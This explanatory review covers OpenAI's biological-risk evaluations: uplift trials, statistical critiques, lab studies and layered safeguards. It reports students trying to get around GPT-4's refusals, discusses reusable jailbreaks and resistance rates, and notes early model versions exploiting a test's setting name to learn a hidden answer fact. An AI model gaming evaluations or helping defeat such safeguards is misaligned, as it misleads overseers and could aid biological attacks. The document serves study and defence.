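# OpenAI's biological risk program: uplift studies, the Los Alamos trial and biodefense plans

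## What uplift means, and the January 2024 study of experts and students

Since 2024, OpenAI has tried to measure how far its AI models could help someone make a biological weapon. It has also restricted that help and begun work on defenses against biological attacks and natural outbreaks. Most of these measurements are of uplift, which is the improvement in what a person can do with an AI model over what they could do with other resources, usually the internet. For example, a model that only repeats the contents of a textbook gives no uplift to someone who already has the book.

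Information uplift is an improvement in finding or writing down the right knowledge, and researchers measure it on paper or on screen. Skill uplift is an improvement in carrying out a procedure by hand in a wet lab, where people handle living cells, liquids and reagents. Improving one does not necessarily improve the other, because much laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing and seldom write down. OpenAI measured information uplift first and turned to skill uplift later, in a trial with Los Alamos National Laboratory.

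Biological knowledge is dual-use, meaning it can be used for both beneficial and harmful ends, so restricting a model's help with biology also limits beneficial work. OpenAI acknowledges that the abilities that make a model useful to a biologist, such as reasoning over biological data or guiding experiments, could also help people with little expertise recreate a known threat.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) contains the company's rules for testing models for severe risks and deciding which safeguards they need. Version 2, dated 15 April 2025, defines two capability levels for biology and chemistry. A model has High capability if it can give "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices ("anyone with a basic relevant technical background") that "enables them to create known biological or chemical threats". OpenAI compares this assistance with unlimited use of the tools that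 existed in 2021, before ChatGPT. A model has Critical capability if it can "enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat vector", or if, once connected to laboratory equipment, it can take a regulated or novel biological threat through the whole engineering or synthesis cycle "without human intervention".

At High, OpenAI must have strong safeguards in place before it releases the model. At Critical, it must halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI promised to revise the framework in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026), but in September it was still applying the Critical threshold for cybersecurity to a new model.

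### How the study worked

OpenAI published its first uplift study on 31 January 2024, when an earlier, beta version of the framework was in force. That version allowed OpenAI to release only models that it scored "medium" or below with safeguards in place, so it needed a way to tell when a model exceeded that level of risk. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) presents the study as a possible "tripwire" for this purpose.

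Other testers had already shown that GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, would sometimes share information relevant to biological threats, but they had mostly not compared it with a search engine. OpenAI therefore recruited 100 people: 50 biologists with PhDs and professional wet-lab experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. It randomly split each group into two arms of 25. One arm could use only the internet and what they already knew, and the other could also use GPT-4. Anyone in an internet-only arm who used generative AI of any kind, including the AI features of search engines, faced disqualification. This rule brings the comparison close to the 2021 baseline that OpenAI later wrote into the framework.

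OpenAI used human participants instead of a fixed list of questions because a person can rephrase a question, correct the model's mistakes and follow up on a promising answer, as a real attacker would. It limited the study to known threats because it believed a model would speed up access to existing knowledge before it could help anyone invent a new threat.

OpenAI divides the making of a biological threat into five stages: ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity firm, wrote one research task for each stage. Every participant did all five tasks in random order, so that practice would not favor one task over another. Each task concerned a different organism and a different process, so a participant could not combine the five answers into a plan for any one weapon.

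OpenAI recorded five outcomes for each task:

- accuracy, or whether the answer contained all the key steps;
- completeness, or whether it contained the tacit details that someone would need to carry those steps out;
- innovation, or whether it offered a new approach;
- the time the participant took;
- how difficult the participant found the task.

All of these except time are scored from 1 to 10. An expert at Gryphon with a PhD in virology graded the first three against a detailed rubric, a second expert confirmed the grades, and an automatic grader built on OpenAI's own model checked them again. The human graders did not know who had used GPT-4. For accuracy, a participant who missed an early step got no credit for more advanced steps in the same part of the answer, on the reasoning that the later steps would fail anyway.

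The public version of GPT-4 often refused dangerous questions. To see what the model could do without refusing, OpenAI gave the experts a research-only model that answered them. The students got the public version. All participants were US citizens or permanent residents, passed a criminal background check, signed a confidentiality agreement and took training in dual-use research, confidentiality and the use of language models. The experts worked at a secure site under supervision, without their phones.

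### What OpenAI found

| Outcome | Experts (research-only GPT-4) | Students (standard GPT-4) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, 10-point scale | +0.88 | +0.25 |
| Completeness, 10-point scale | +0.82 | +0.41 |
| Innovation | no gain, low scores throughout | no gain, low scores throughout |
| Time | no saving | no saving |
| Self-rated difficulty | no clear difference | no clear difference |

The figures are average differences between the group with GPT-4 and the group without it. None was statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for the number of tests it ran. OpenAI called the result "at most a mild uplift" in accuracy, too small to be conclusive.

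The experts gained more than three times as much accuracy as the students, but the table doesn't show that expertise was the reason, since the experts also had a less restricted model. A simple text search found refusals in about 10% of the students' conversations with GPT-4 and about 1% of the experts', and OpenAI noticed students spending a good deal of time trying to get around the safeguards. The students had a median age of 25 and were more educated and experienced than OpenAI had expected, so the company declined to draw strong conclusions from their scores or from comparing them with the experts'. Still, on magnification and formulation, students with GPT-4 scored about as well as experts without it.

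The completeness figures should be discounted somewhat, because language models write long answers, and a person copying from one will record details that someone working from web pages might understand but not write down. OpenAI could not distinguish greater knowledge from longer answers. However, participants in the GPT-4 arms were free to ignore the model, and a few did, so the averages measure the effect of having access to GPT-4, which may be smaller than the effect of using it.

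OpenAI's researchers also learned that step-by-step methods and troubleshooting advice, even for quite dangerous agents, were easier to find online than they had expected. Biological terrorism has nonetheless been rare, and OpenAI inferred that a lack of laboratory access and training in fields such as microbiology was more likely to hold attackers back than a lack of information. If so, a study of written answers misses the harder part of the problem. OpenAI acknowledges that the tasks test access to information, which is not enough on its own to make a weapon.

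Another limitation is that the setting differed from a real attempt. Participants worked alone in supervised five-hour sessions, whereas some past attackers worked in groups. The time limit probably mattered little within the study, since only two of the 100 participants failed to finish and the median time was about three hours. GPT-4 had no browsing or data-analysis tools, which OpenAI thought could have made it noticeably more useful.

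RAND, a US research institute, addressed a similar question in a 2024 red-team study, in which testers played the attacker. By OpenAI's account, Mouton and colleagues at RAND concluded that language models did not, at that time, increase access to information about biological threats. OpenAI suggested several reasons why its own reading differed. It had more participants and a different scoring rubric, its experts used a model that did not refuse, and its participants worked alone for a few hours, while RAND's worked in teams for much longer. These reasons are plausible. For example, a team with plenty of time may find on the web most of what a model would have supplied. But OpenAI's differences were not significant either, so OpenAI and RAND disagreed largely about how much to make of a small positive result.

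### Why a gain of 0.88 points was not significant

A significance test gives a p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if GPT-4 had no effect. By convention, a result counts as significant when the p-value is below 0.05. When there is no real effect, a single test therefore has a 5% chance of a false alarm. The chance of at least one false alarm rises to 64% with twenty independent tests and 92% with fifty.

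The Bonferroni correction accounts for multiple tests by dividing the 0.05 significance threshold by the number of tests. OpenAI ran a one-sided t-test, which compares two averages and looks only for a gain, for each outcome, task and group. It does not state the total number of tests. If there were 50, from five outcomes, five tasks and two groups, the threshold for each test would fall from 0.05 to 0.001.

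A stricter threshold makes real effects easier to miss. Statistical power is the probability that a study will detect an effect that exists, and researchers usually aim for 80%. With 25 people in each arm, a one-sided test at 0.05 has 80% power only for effects of about 0.7 standard deviations or larger (a standard deviation is the typical distance of a score from the average). Correcting for 50 tests raises that minimum to about 1.1 standard deviations.

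Suppose, to keep the arithmetic easy, that scores on one task had a standard deviation of 2 points. The study could then reliably detect a gain of 1.4 points without the correction and 2.2 points with it. If GPT-4 truly raised experts' scores on that task by 0.88 points, the study would detect the gain a little less than half the time without the correction and about one time in twenty with it. Detecting it 80% of the time would take about 65 people per arm without the correction and about 160 with it.

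OpenAI acknowledged that its sample allowed it to detect "only very large effect sizes". It kept the study small partly to save money and time. It also wanted to minimize the number of participants because everyone who takes such a test learns more about biological threats, a particular concern if other developers were going to run similar studies.

### Marcus's objection

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and professor emeritus at New York University, argued that OpenAI had understated the danger by using the wrong test. He wrote that the Bonferroni correction exists to stop "fishing expeditions", in which a scientist with no prior hypothesis tries many correlations and reports the one that happens to work. OpenAI had a hypothesis from the start, that access to a language model makes people more accurate. It could have checked this with a single test of total accuracy, which would have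 needed no correction.

OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the difference would have been statistically significant if it had assessed only total accuracy, and so made no adjustment for multiple comparisons. A total can show a significant difference even when none of its parts do, because averaging reduces noise. On the assumption above, if a person's five scores were unrelated, the standard deviation of their average would be about 0.9 points instead of 2. Real scores are correlated, since a good biologist tends to do well on all five tasks, so averaging would still reduce the noise, but by less.

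Marcus is right on this central point. The correction suits a claim about a particular task, for example that GPT-4 helps with acquisition, but it is poorly suited to the general question the study was meant to answer. "Not significant" is therefore a poor summary of the accuracy result, and the concession in OpenAI's footnote belonged in the main text. The footnote doesn't settle the matter, though, because OpenAI gives no p-value with it and doesn't make clear whether it covers the experts, the students or both. OpenAI also doesn't mention having chosen total accuracy as the main outcome in advance, and an outcome chosen after the data are in carries less weight. Marcus called for a larger group of experts and a single preregistered test, one whose method the researchers fix publicly before they begin.

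Marcus's other numbers are weaker. He points out that on the formulation task, 4 of the 25 experts with GPT-4 scored at least 8 out of 10, OpenAI's working threshold for concern, compared with 1 of the 25 without it. He offers one possible interpretation, that GPT-4 made experts four times more likely to succeed. Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts like these, gives a one-sided p-value of about 0.17. This means that if GPT-4 made no difference, a gap at least this large in its favor would still occur about one time in six. With one success in the group without GPT-4, the GPT-4 group would have needed six for the p-value to fall just below 0.05. Marcus also chose this task after seeing the results for all of them, which made him more likely to pick out a difference due to chance.

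Marcus then observes that experts with GPT-4 did better on all five tasks, and compares this to five coins all landing tails, a chance of 1 in 32. But the five results were not independent like coin tosses, because the same 25 experts with GPT-4 and the same 25 without it did every task. If the random split happened to put a few stronger biologists in the GPT-4 arm, all five results would lean toward GPT-4. Under a standard model in which scores on any two tasks correlate at 0.5, the chance of this happening by luck on all five is 1 in 6. If the tasks were perfectly correlated, it would be 1 in 2. The pattern is weak evidence for Marcus's view, not the near-proof he takes it for.

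Marcus also took the results to mean that experts were the ones to worry about, because few non-experts scored highly. The difference between the two versions of GPT-4 weakens that reading. If refusals held the students back, their small gain partly reflects GPT-4's safeguards and gives little idea of what students could do with a model that had none.

He is more convincing when he warns that failing to find a significant effect does not show that there is none, and that a reassuring result for GPT-4 would not be evidence about its successors. OpenAI did not claim otherwise. It wrote that future systems might provide "sizable benefits to malicious actors", and by July 2026 it was treating three new models as High in biological and chemical risk, according to its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026).

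### Missed dangers and false alarms

OpenAI and Marcus largely agree that a false negative may do far more harm than a false positive in testing a model for danger. OpenAI notes that many statistical methods aim to limit false positives, because researchers in most fields worry more about discoveries that aren't real. In a safety test, a false positive leads to some unnecessary caution, but a false negative can lead a company to release a model that helps an attacker. By that reasoning, a sample of 25 people per arm and a heavily corrected threshold are a poor way to detect danger, since together they miss most moderate effects.

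A developer could instead decide in advance how much uplift is too much, and treat a model as dangerous unless the data ruled out an effect of that size. OpenAI had no such figure in January 2024. It used 8 out of 10 as a provisional cut-off, tried others in an appendix, and wrote that it was "not yet clear what level of increased information access would actually be dangerous". It added that the answer would change as the technology for turning written instructions into physical organisms became easier to get.

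## The Los Alamos trial and later laboratory evidence

OpenAI's first study relied on written answers, so it could not test laboratory skill. On 10 July, OpenAI (2024) announced a partnership with Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research center, to test whether a model could help people do biological lab work.

OpenAI and Los Alamos planned to give both experts and novices GPT-4o, a model that could take in speech and images. A novice could show the model a lab bench through a camera and ask what to do next, instead of describing the problem in writing. The tasks would be safe, standard stand-ins for more complex dual-use work. Accounts differed on who would take part. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2024) wrote only of testing experts, while Axios' *OpenAI partners with Los Alamos to study AI in the lab* (2024) described the first experiment as helping someone who might have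 no skill in molecular biology.

The study published in December 2025 was narrower. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) covers ten Los Alamos employees, none of whom had worked in a wet lab. They typed their questions to ChatGPT o1, an OpenAI reasoning model, and the researchers encouraged them to use its "deep research" mode, which searches the web and writes a long report. The paper covers no experts, so it can't answer OpenAI's question about how much a model helps trained professionals at the bench. It gives no reason for leaving them out.

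The researchers gave up voice and video because volunteers in the early sessions found the multimodal version distracting. Some disliked its voice or its frequent questions, others struggled to position the camera, and most ended up relying on the text. The model also kept telling them to press a red button on equipment that had no red button. This "red-button problem" seemed to go away with o1 and deep research, although participants complained that o1's long answers slowed them down. Because the researchers changed the model and the interface together, they can't tell which change helped. *Press the Red Button, Dave* (2026), a University of Virginia commentary on the paper, notes that a confident mistake like this can waste hours in a laboratory and tempt people to improvise unsafely.

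Los Alamos ran the trial and paid for it through its internal research program and a fellowship for Romero-Severson. All four authors work at the laboratory. OpenAI supplied technical advice and access to the models.

### Ten people and a three-day task

Participants had three days to put a piece of foreign DNA into bacteria, get the bacteria to make proinsulin (the precursor of insulin) and prepare a sample for analysis. The laboratory provided all the equipment and materials. Five people could use only the internet, and the other five could also use ChatGPT. Anyone who failed could try a second time.

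| Outcome | ChatGPT and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Finished on the first attempt | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Finished within two attempts | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Analysis confirmed proinsulin | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

These counts follow the paper's table of individual results. The paper's text mentions only one additional success in the internet group on the second attempt, but the table shows two, and only two fits the stated total of three.

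Chance could easily produce a first-attempt difference this large. If ChatGPT made no difference, the same four people would have finished whichever group they were in. Of the 210 ways to choose four people out of ten, 50 put three of the four in the ChatGPT group and 5 put all four there. The probability of a lead at least this large for ChatGPT is therefore 55 in 210, or 26%. The two-sided version of Fisher's exact test also counts equally large leads for the internet group, which gives a p-value of 0.52. With one success in the internet group, the p-value would have fallen just below 0.05 only if all five people with ChatGPT had finished.

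The help participants received makes the counts harder to interpret. A biologist offered help to anyone who was stuck and gave brief guidance before a second attempt. This suits a pilot because researchers can observe people at every stage of the task, but neither group's score measures what a novice can do alone. The help may have hidden some uplift by rescuing people who couldn't find what they needed on the internet. It may also have exaggerated uplift, because the biologist could suggest another prompt for ChatGPT.

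The task was also too easy. A trial can reveal uplift only if most people fail without the model, but three of the five internet users succeeded. Romero-Severson and colleagues acknowledge that this gave their task "low resolving power", though they warn that the expert help makes even that judgment uncertain.

Five months before the paper appeared, Los Alamos National Laboratory described the work more confidently in *The science behind human-AI interactions in biological research* (2025), which said the findings "show ways AI can uplift the skills of novice actors". It didn't mention the internet-only group, the number of participants or how many succeeded. The paper describes the results as "consistent with skills-based uplift occurring" and calls for more participants. That wording is more defensible, but the results are equally consistent with no uplift.

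### The case for studying mechanisms

Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that uplift studies shouldn't aim for statistical significance, because people vary too much in aptitude and motivation and laboratory studies will usually be too small. They would rather record which mistakes participants make at each step and how participants use the model. One or more large studies could then show where models help, and developers could build automated tests for those points and run them on every new model.

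The red-button problem is their best example. A pass-or-fail score would not have shown it. The problem also led them to consider a safeguard in which a model refuses to give specific instructions for operating common laboratory equipment.

Observation can reveal things that a score cannot. But a claim about how a model helps is causal, so it still needs a comparison. When someone gets past an obstacle using ChatGPT, an observer can't tell whether a search engine would have worked as well.

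The paper's rule of thumb for study size has a similar weakness. It suggests an AI group about as large as the inverse of the probability that an attacker would give up on the model after a failed attempt. For a determined attacker with a 1% chance of giving up, that means at least 100 people, which the paper connects with detecting uplift that occurs about 1% of the time. But the chance of giving up and the chance of succeeding are different quantities. Even if both were 1%, a group of 100 would contain no successes 37% of the time, and a single success would not show that the model had caused it.

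They also write that nobody currently uses uplift studies for "go/no-go" decisions. OpenAI's framework comes close to requiring such a decision, since the company must decide whether a model has High capability before releasing it. That depends on how much the model helps, which a list of mistakes can't measure.

### Active Site's trial of 153 novices

Active Site, a research nonprofit formerly called Panoplia Laboratories, ran a far larger trial in the summer of 2025, described in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests. Most participants were undergraduates, and none had more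 than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques.

Participants worked in the laboratory for four hours a day, five days a week, for eight weeks. The five tasks modeled parts of the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence, and the researchers used a virus that cannot replicate on its own. They gave participants goals but no protocols. Participants chose their own materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, and could try as often as they liked. No expert helped them. The people who judged their samples did not know which participants had used AI.

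The researchers registered one main outcome in advance, as Marcus had urged OpenAI to do. The outcome was whether a participant completed all three core tasks (cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production). Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed all three, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the rates for each task.

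| Task | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Micropipetting (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Cell culture (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Molecular cloning (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Virus production (core) | 18% | 12% |
| RNA quantification (extension) | 10% | 7% |

Cell culture came closest to a significant difference, with a p-value of 0.059. Among people who attended nearly every session, 80% of the AI group succeeded, against 63% of the other group, which was a significant difference. The AI group as a whole succeeded at this task about six days sooner. It was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked, but participants had to pass one step to reach the next, so these are not 22 separate pieces of evidence.

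Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in an analysis they devised after seeing the data, and estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.6. AI most likely gave a modest benefit that the trial was too small to confirm. The researchers had planned for success rates of 19% without AI and 40% with it, but novices found the work much harder than expected. If AI had truly raised completion of the core tasks from 6.6% to about 12%, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the difference.

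For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues had asked 77 people to predict the main result. The median forecast was 12% without AI and 27% with it. Virologists were the least accurate, predicting 30% and 40%, while superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions, predicted 8% and 16%.

Most forecasters clearly overestimated how many novices would succeed with AI, since four successes in 77 are not compatible with a true rate of 27%. They may not have overestimated the relative benefit, because their medians imply that AI would slightly more than double the success rate, which is within the trial's 95% confidence interval for that ratio (0.24 to 2.62). Much of the surprise was how hard the work is for a beginner, with or without AI. After seeing the results, the median forecaster lowered their estimate of the chance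 of a very large human-caused outbreak in 2028 from 0.3% to 0.2%, and expected 7% of novices with AI to succeed if Active Site repeated the trial in 2026.

Time would be a bigger obstacle to repeating the trial than money. According to a co-author's account published by METR (2026), an AI evaluation organization, the trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year to prepare. Four new frontier models came out while it was running. The co-author therefore proposes running trials about twice a year to check the quicker tests that developers run before each release. The Los Alamos researchers recommend a similar approach.

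### Why novices gained more on screen

Novices did much better with AI on tasks that required no lab work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) studied 57 novices for Scale AI, which supplies and tests AI training data, and SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit. Ten had backgrounds outside science and answered written questions. The other 47 had scientific and programming experience and worked on longer coding problems. Participants had up to 13 hours for the most involved tasks.

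Zhang and colleagues describe novices with AI as 4.16 times more accurate than those with only the internet, but this figure compares odds, the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one. Accuracy was about 5% with only the internet and just over 17% with AI, roughly three and a half times as high. On a virology troubleshooting test, novices scored 28% with AI and 5% without it, while experts without AI scored 22%.

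Both studies used models from mid-2025, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, so newer models can't explain the contrast with Active Site's result. The o1 model in the Los Alamos pilot was older. The results differ mostly because of what the participants had to produce. In on-screen tasks, a model's answer can be the finished product. About 80% of the novices with AI got direct answers to key questions from it, and the models working alone often outscored the people using them. Participants in the laboratory had to turn advice into careful movements and judge by eye whether cells were healthy. Both groups in Hong and colleagues' trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any AI model.

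The scoring also differed. Novices taking on-screen tests earned credit for each correct answer, but those in the laboratory had to complete all three core tasks to pass the main outcome.

One exception in the on-screen study supports this explanation. On a long virology problem, the researchers gave everyone the key scientific paper, and the AI group did no better than the other group (53% against 58%). A model may add little once people have the right source. However, the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions for this problem, which weakens the comparison.

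*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a September review, also concludes from the two studies that uplift may be much greater in digital analysis than in physical work. But *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a reanalysis of Active Site's records, suggests that poor manual skill was only part of the problem. The researchers worked with colleagues at SecureBio and RAND to compare participants' laboratory notebooks with their AI conversations. They concentrated on molecular cloning, the one task on which the AI group did worse.

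Before starting that task at the bench, participants had to work out on a computer which pieces of DNA to join. The models often gave wrong advice. Of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials, the original analysis counted 56 as having chosen correctly, but many of them had requested several pieces and then used the wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 made their last attempt with a combination and a method that could have worked, and 12 of those succeeded.

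Some failures that looked like a lack of skill were due to a lack of correct information. Of the 48 people who requested materials but did not complete the task, 31 had already made a mistake that ruled out success before manual skill mattered. Of the 29 who had made no such mistake, 12 succeeded, so the success rate at the hands-on stage could be as high as 41%, instead of the 21% that the original count implied. Those 29 may have been more capable than the rest, so better advice would not necessarily have brought everyone up to 41%.

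That matters for forecasts of skill uplift, because models can get better at giving information without improving anyone's manual skill in the lab. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written prompts better. They expect that a new trial could find more uplift.

### GPT-5 and the cloning protocol

OpenAI's next laboratory experiment tested what a model could contribute when trained scientists did the lab work. For *Measuring AI’s capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025), OpenAI worked with Red Queen Bio, a biosecurity start-up in which it has invested. GPT-5 proposed changes to a standard method of copying DNA in bacteria, scientists carried them out, and the model used the results to propose more. The scientists answered the model's clarifying questions but did not otherwise steer it.

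The best protocol produced 79 times as many correct copies as the standard one from the same amount of DNA. A new way of joining the DNA accounted for a 2.6-fold gain, and a simple change in how the scientists handled the bacteria for a 36-fold gain. OpenAI confirmed the final results with three repeats, though many other promising reactions had smaller effects when retested. OpenAI does not expect the new joining method to replace the usual one for most purposes.

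The 79-fold figure is not direct evidence about novices, because the people at the bench already knew how to do the work and the experiment measured the protocol's yield, not whether a person could complete it. The experiment doesn't measure uplift for experts either, because it had no comparison group of scientists trying to improve the same protocol without GPT-5. It is more relevant to the framework's Critical level, which concerns new threats and work without human help.

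The partners also built a robot that could carry out protocols written in plain English. It reproduced most of the relative improvement from an early version of GPT-5's method, but produced only about a tenth as many bacterial colonies as the human scientists. If such robots become reliable and widely available, a lack of manual skill will hold fewer people back.

OpenAI's more recent laboratory tests have also focused on models. In November 2026 it introduced BioBasicsBench, a set of 100 routine tasks that test how well AI agents interpret raw experimental data, described in OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*. The same month, Turner (2026) described an outside evaluation of how much of a simulated laboratory workflow GPT-6.2 Astra could complete on its own, in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*. Neither evaluation measures what a novice can do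 with a model's help.

In June 2025, OpenAI said it was investing in wet-lab studies of novices working on harmless proxy tasks. It does not appear to have published any results, and no new wet-lab trial with novices seems to have come out in the second half of 2026. The best direct evidence on skill uplift therefore still concerns the models of mid-2025.

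## The June 2025 plan, its safeguards and outside tests of them

OpenAI restricted its models before it had laboratory evidence. On 18 June 2025, before Active Site had any results from its trial, OpenAI said in a published plan that it expected its coming models to reach High capability in biology. *OpenAI warns its future models will have a higher risk* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Johannes Heidecke, the company's head of safety systems, said some successors of its reasoning model o3 would reach that level. Heidecke was more worried about people copying threats that experts already know well than about new ones.

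The plan gives no test scores to support this forecast. OpenAI conceded that its assessments rest on "hard-to-test assumptions" about how someone would make a weapon and can't definitively predict real misuse. It also said that an attacker would still need a laboratory and sensitive materials, but that these barriers are not absolute. OpenAI acted anyway because it thought it unacceptable to wait for a biological attack before deciding how strong its safeguards should be.

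This caution is reasonable for a rare but very large harm, since the first clear proof might be an attack. But a High rating may mean only that OpenAI could not rule out that a model could help a novice. It does not show that the model has done so.

### What each safeguard is meant to stop

OpenAI trains its models to refuse plainly harmful requests. Dual-use requests, such as questions about virology experiments or genetic engineering, are harder to handle because many people have good reasons for asking. For these, the models give the general public high-level explanations without step-by-step instructions or help with failed experiments. This leaves out detail that an expert can often fill in but a novice usually can't. Rodriguez and colleagues' reanalysis gives this approach some support, since wrong advice stopped many of Active Site's novices before their manual skill mattered.

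Because this training sometimes fails, OpenAI also runs monitors that block unsafe responses. A block triggers an automated review and, when needed, a human one. OpenAI reports each model's tests and safeguards in a system card. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a fast classifier now picks out conversations about biology, and a second model judges whether a response breaks the company's rules. OpenAI trains the model's refusals separately from the classifiers, so a single request is less likely to defeat both.

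Account enforcement targets people who keep trying. OpenAI can suspend an account, investigate the user and, in egregious cases, notify the police. It assumes that an attacker would need repeated, tailored help over many steps, so it worries less about one bad answer than about a long series of them. If the safeguards stopped nine in ten dangerous requests at random, an attacker who needed ten answers would have to make about 100 requests on average, which would give OpenAI about 90 blocked requests to notice.

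This reasoning fails if the attacker finds a reusable jailbreak, a way past the safeguards that works on many different requests. OpenAI used more than 700,000 hours of AI-chip time to search for such jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. Heidecke had set a stricter standard in 2025. Nolan quotes him as saying that even "one in 100,000 performance" would not be sufficient and that OpenAI needed "near perfection". At that failure rate, ten of every million dangerous requests would get through. Heidecke's standard fits OpenAI's later reasoning only if it applies to stopping a whole project rather than blocking every dangerous answer.

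Red teams try to break all these defenses together, as a determined attacker would. Most security testers can't judge whether a biological answer is dangerous, and most biologists have little experience exploiting a model's weaknesses, so OpenAI pairs the two for its most sophisticated tests.

The remaining layer protects the model's weights, the numbers a computer needs to run it. Someone who stole them could run the model without OpenAI's monitors and try to train away its refusals. OpenAI limits who can reach the weights, controls what data leaves its systems and runs a program to detect threats from insiders.

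OpenAI's leadership decides whether to release a model. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company, assesses the strength of the safeguards and the remaining risk, then advises on whether to go ahead. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions. OpenAI may delay a release, limit who can use the model or turn off some features. Outside experts advise and test, but they have no vote on release under the plan.

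### The High rating, from ChatGPT agent to GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI first applied the High rating a month after publishing the plan. On 17 July 2025, it released ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web, run code and carry out long research tasks, along with the *ChatGPT agent System Card*. OpenAI treated the model as High while acknowledging that it did not have "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice. It then made the same decision about gpt-5-thinking, the reasoning model in GPT-5.

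In July 2026, OpenAI extended the rating to all three GPT-5.6 models: the flagship Sol, the cheaper Terra and the small, fast Luna. It had never before rated the smaller, faster models in a family as High in any risk category. OpenAI adjusted the safeguards to each model. For example, it listed classifiers for Sol and Terra, but not for Luna, that monitored the model's internal activity and could interrupt an answer.

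Cheaper models matter because an attacker can choose whichever capable model is easiest to misuse. In September 2026, OpenAI tested the GPT-6 family against a fixed set of jailbreak prompts about severe biological harm, with the monitors off. GPT-6 Astra, the flagship, resisted 98% of them, GPT-6 Sol 81% and GPT-6 Luna 73%. The two cheaper models, which OpenAI also rated High, depend more on the monitors. GPT-5.6 Sol resisted 10%, but this comparison exaggerates the improvement because attacker models had written the prompts specifically to defeat earlier models.

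OpenAI uses four written tests to decide whether to rate a model High. GPT-6 Astra passed three of them once OpenAI counted refusals as correct answers. OpenAI counts refusals this way because a model may refuse a question it could have answered.

| Test | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct | OpenAI's threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 56% | 63% | 31% |
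| Errors in published protocols | 41% | 45% | 54% |
| Tacit knowledge, multiple choice | 63% | 90% | 80% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | 48% | 63% | 36% |

The tacit-knowledge result depends on this adjustment, but Astra would also exceed the threshold if the questions it declined were left out. The two scores imply that it declined about 16 of the 60 questions and answered about 38 of the other 44 correctly, or 86%.

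The thresholds are rough. For three of the tests, OpenAI set the threshold at about the 80th percentile of expert scores. Only 12 experts took the test on unpublished protocols, so two or three people largely determined that threshold. OpenAI also thinks that this test and the tacit-knowledge test may no longer distinguish stronger models from weaker ones, and is considering dropping both.

Like the January 2024 study, all four tests measure knowledge, not what a novice could make. OpenAI suspects that tacit knowledge and troubleshooting are among the main obstacles for novices, so it uses questions about them as a substitute for laboratory evidence. Active Site's results suggest that a model can score highly but provide little measurable benefit in the lab. OpenAI calls its rating precautionary and says that further wet-lab studies "may ultimately change this conclusion", but it doesn't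 say what result would be enough.

Astra passed none of the four tests for Critical capability, which cover protein function, interactions between viruses and their hosts, and viral evolution. On one protein test it scored 0.528, almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol and below the threshold of 0.600. OpenAI says three of these thresholds are difficult to set, and it based them partly on a survey of 14 outside experts. It also retired an older test after finding that some early versions of the model had worked out a hidden fact about the answers from the name of a setting in the test software.

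GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, released in November, are also rated High (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier*, 2026). OpenAI added exploratory tests of research ability for this release. Turner describes one that used 21 unpublished results from seven academics and required a model to predict whether experiments would support particular hypotheses. This ability matters more to an expert looking for something new than to a novice following a known method.

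By September, OpenAI's promised revision of the framework had not changed the biology levels, and in November the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) still grouped its biology tests under High and Critical.

### What outside assessors found

The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, welcomed the ChatGPT agent launch. In *ChatGPT Agent Setting Industry Leading Example for Biosecurity Safeguards*, Teran praised OpenAI for rating the model High without definitive evidence, for its detailed system card and for its continuous monitoring. According to Teran, OpenAI blocked direct requests for help with biological weapons, usually gave only general answers on dual-use topics, and allowed basic science.

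This was a judgment of OpenAI's policy, not a test of the safeguards. Teran left open how well the safeguards would resist jailbreaks, how quickly OpenAI would notice a malicious user and how it would vet researchers who needed more help.

SecureBio, the biosecurity nonprofit that worked on the study of novices' on-screen tasks, has tested several models before their release. It had access to GPT-5.5 for about a week in April 2026, with OpenAI's biological content filters turned off. The model scored 52% on SecureBio's virology test, higher than any of the experts who had taken it. Three biologists also spent about 22 hours questioning early versions of the model.

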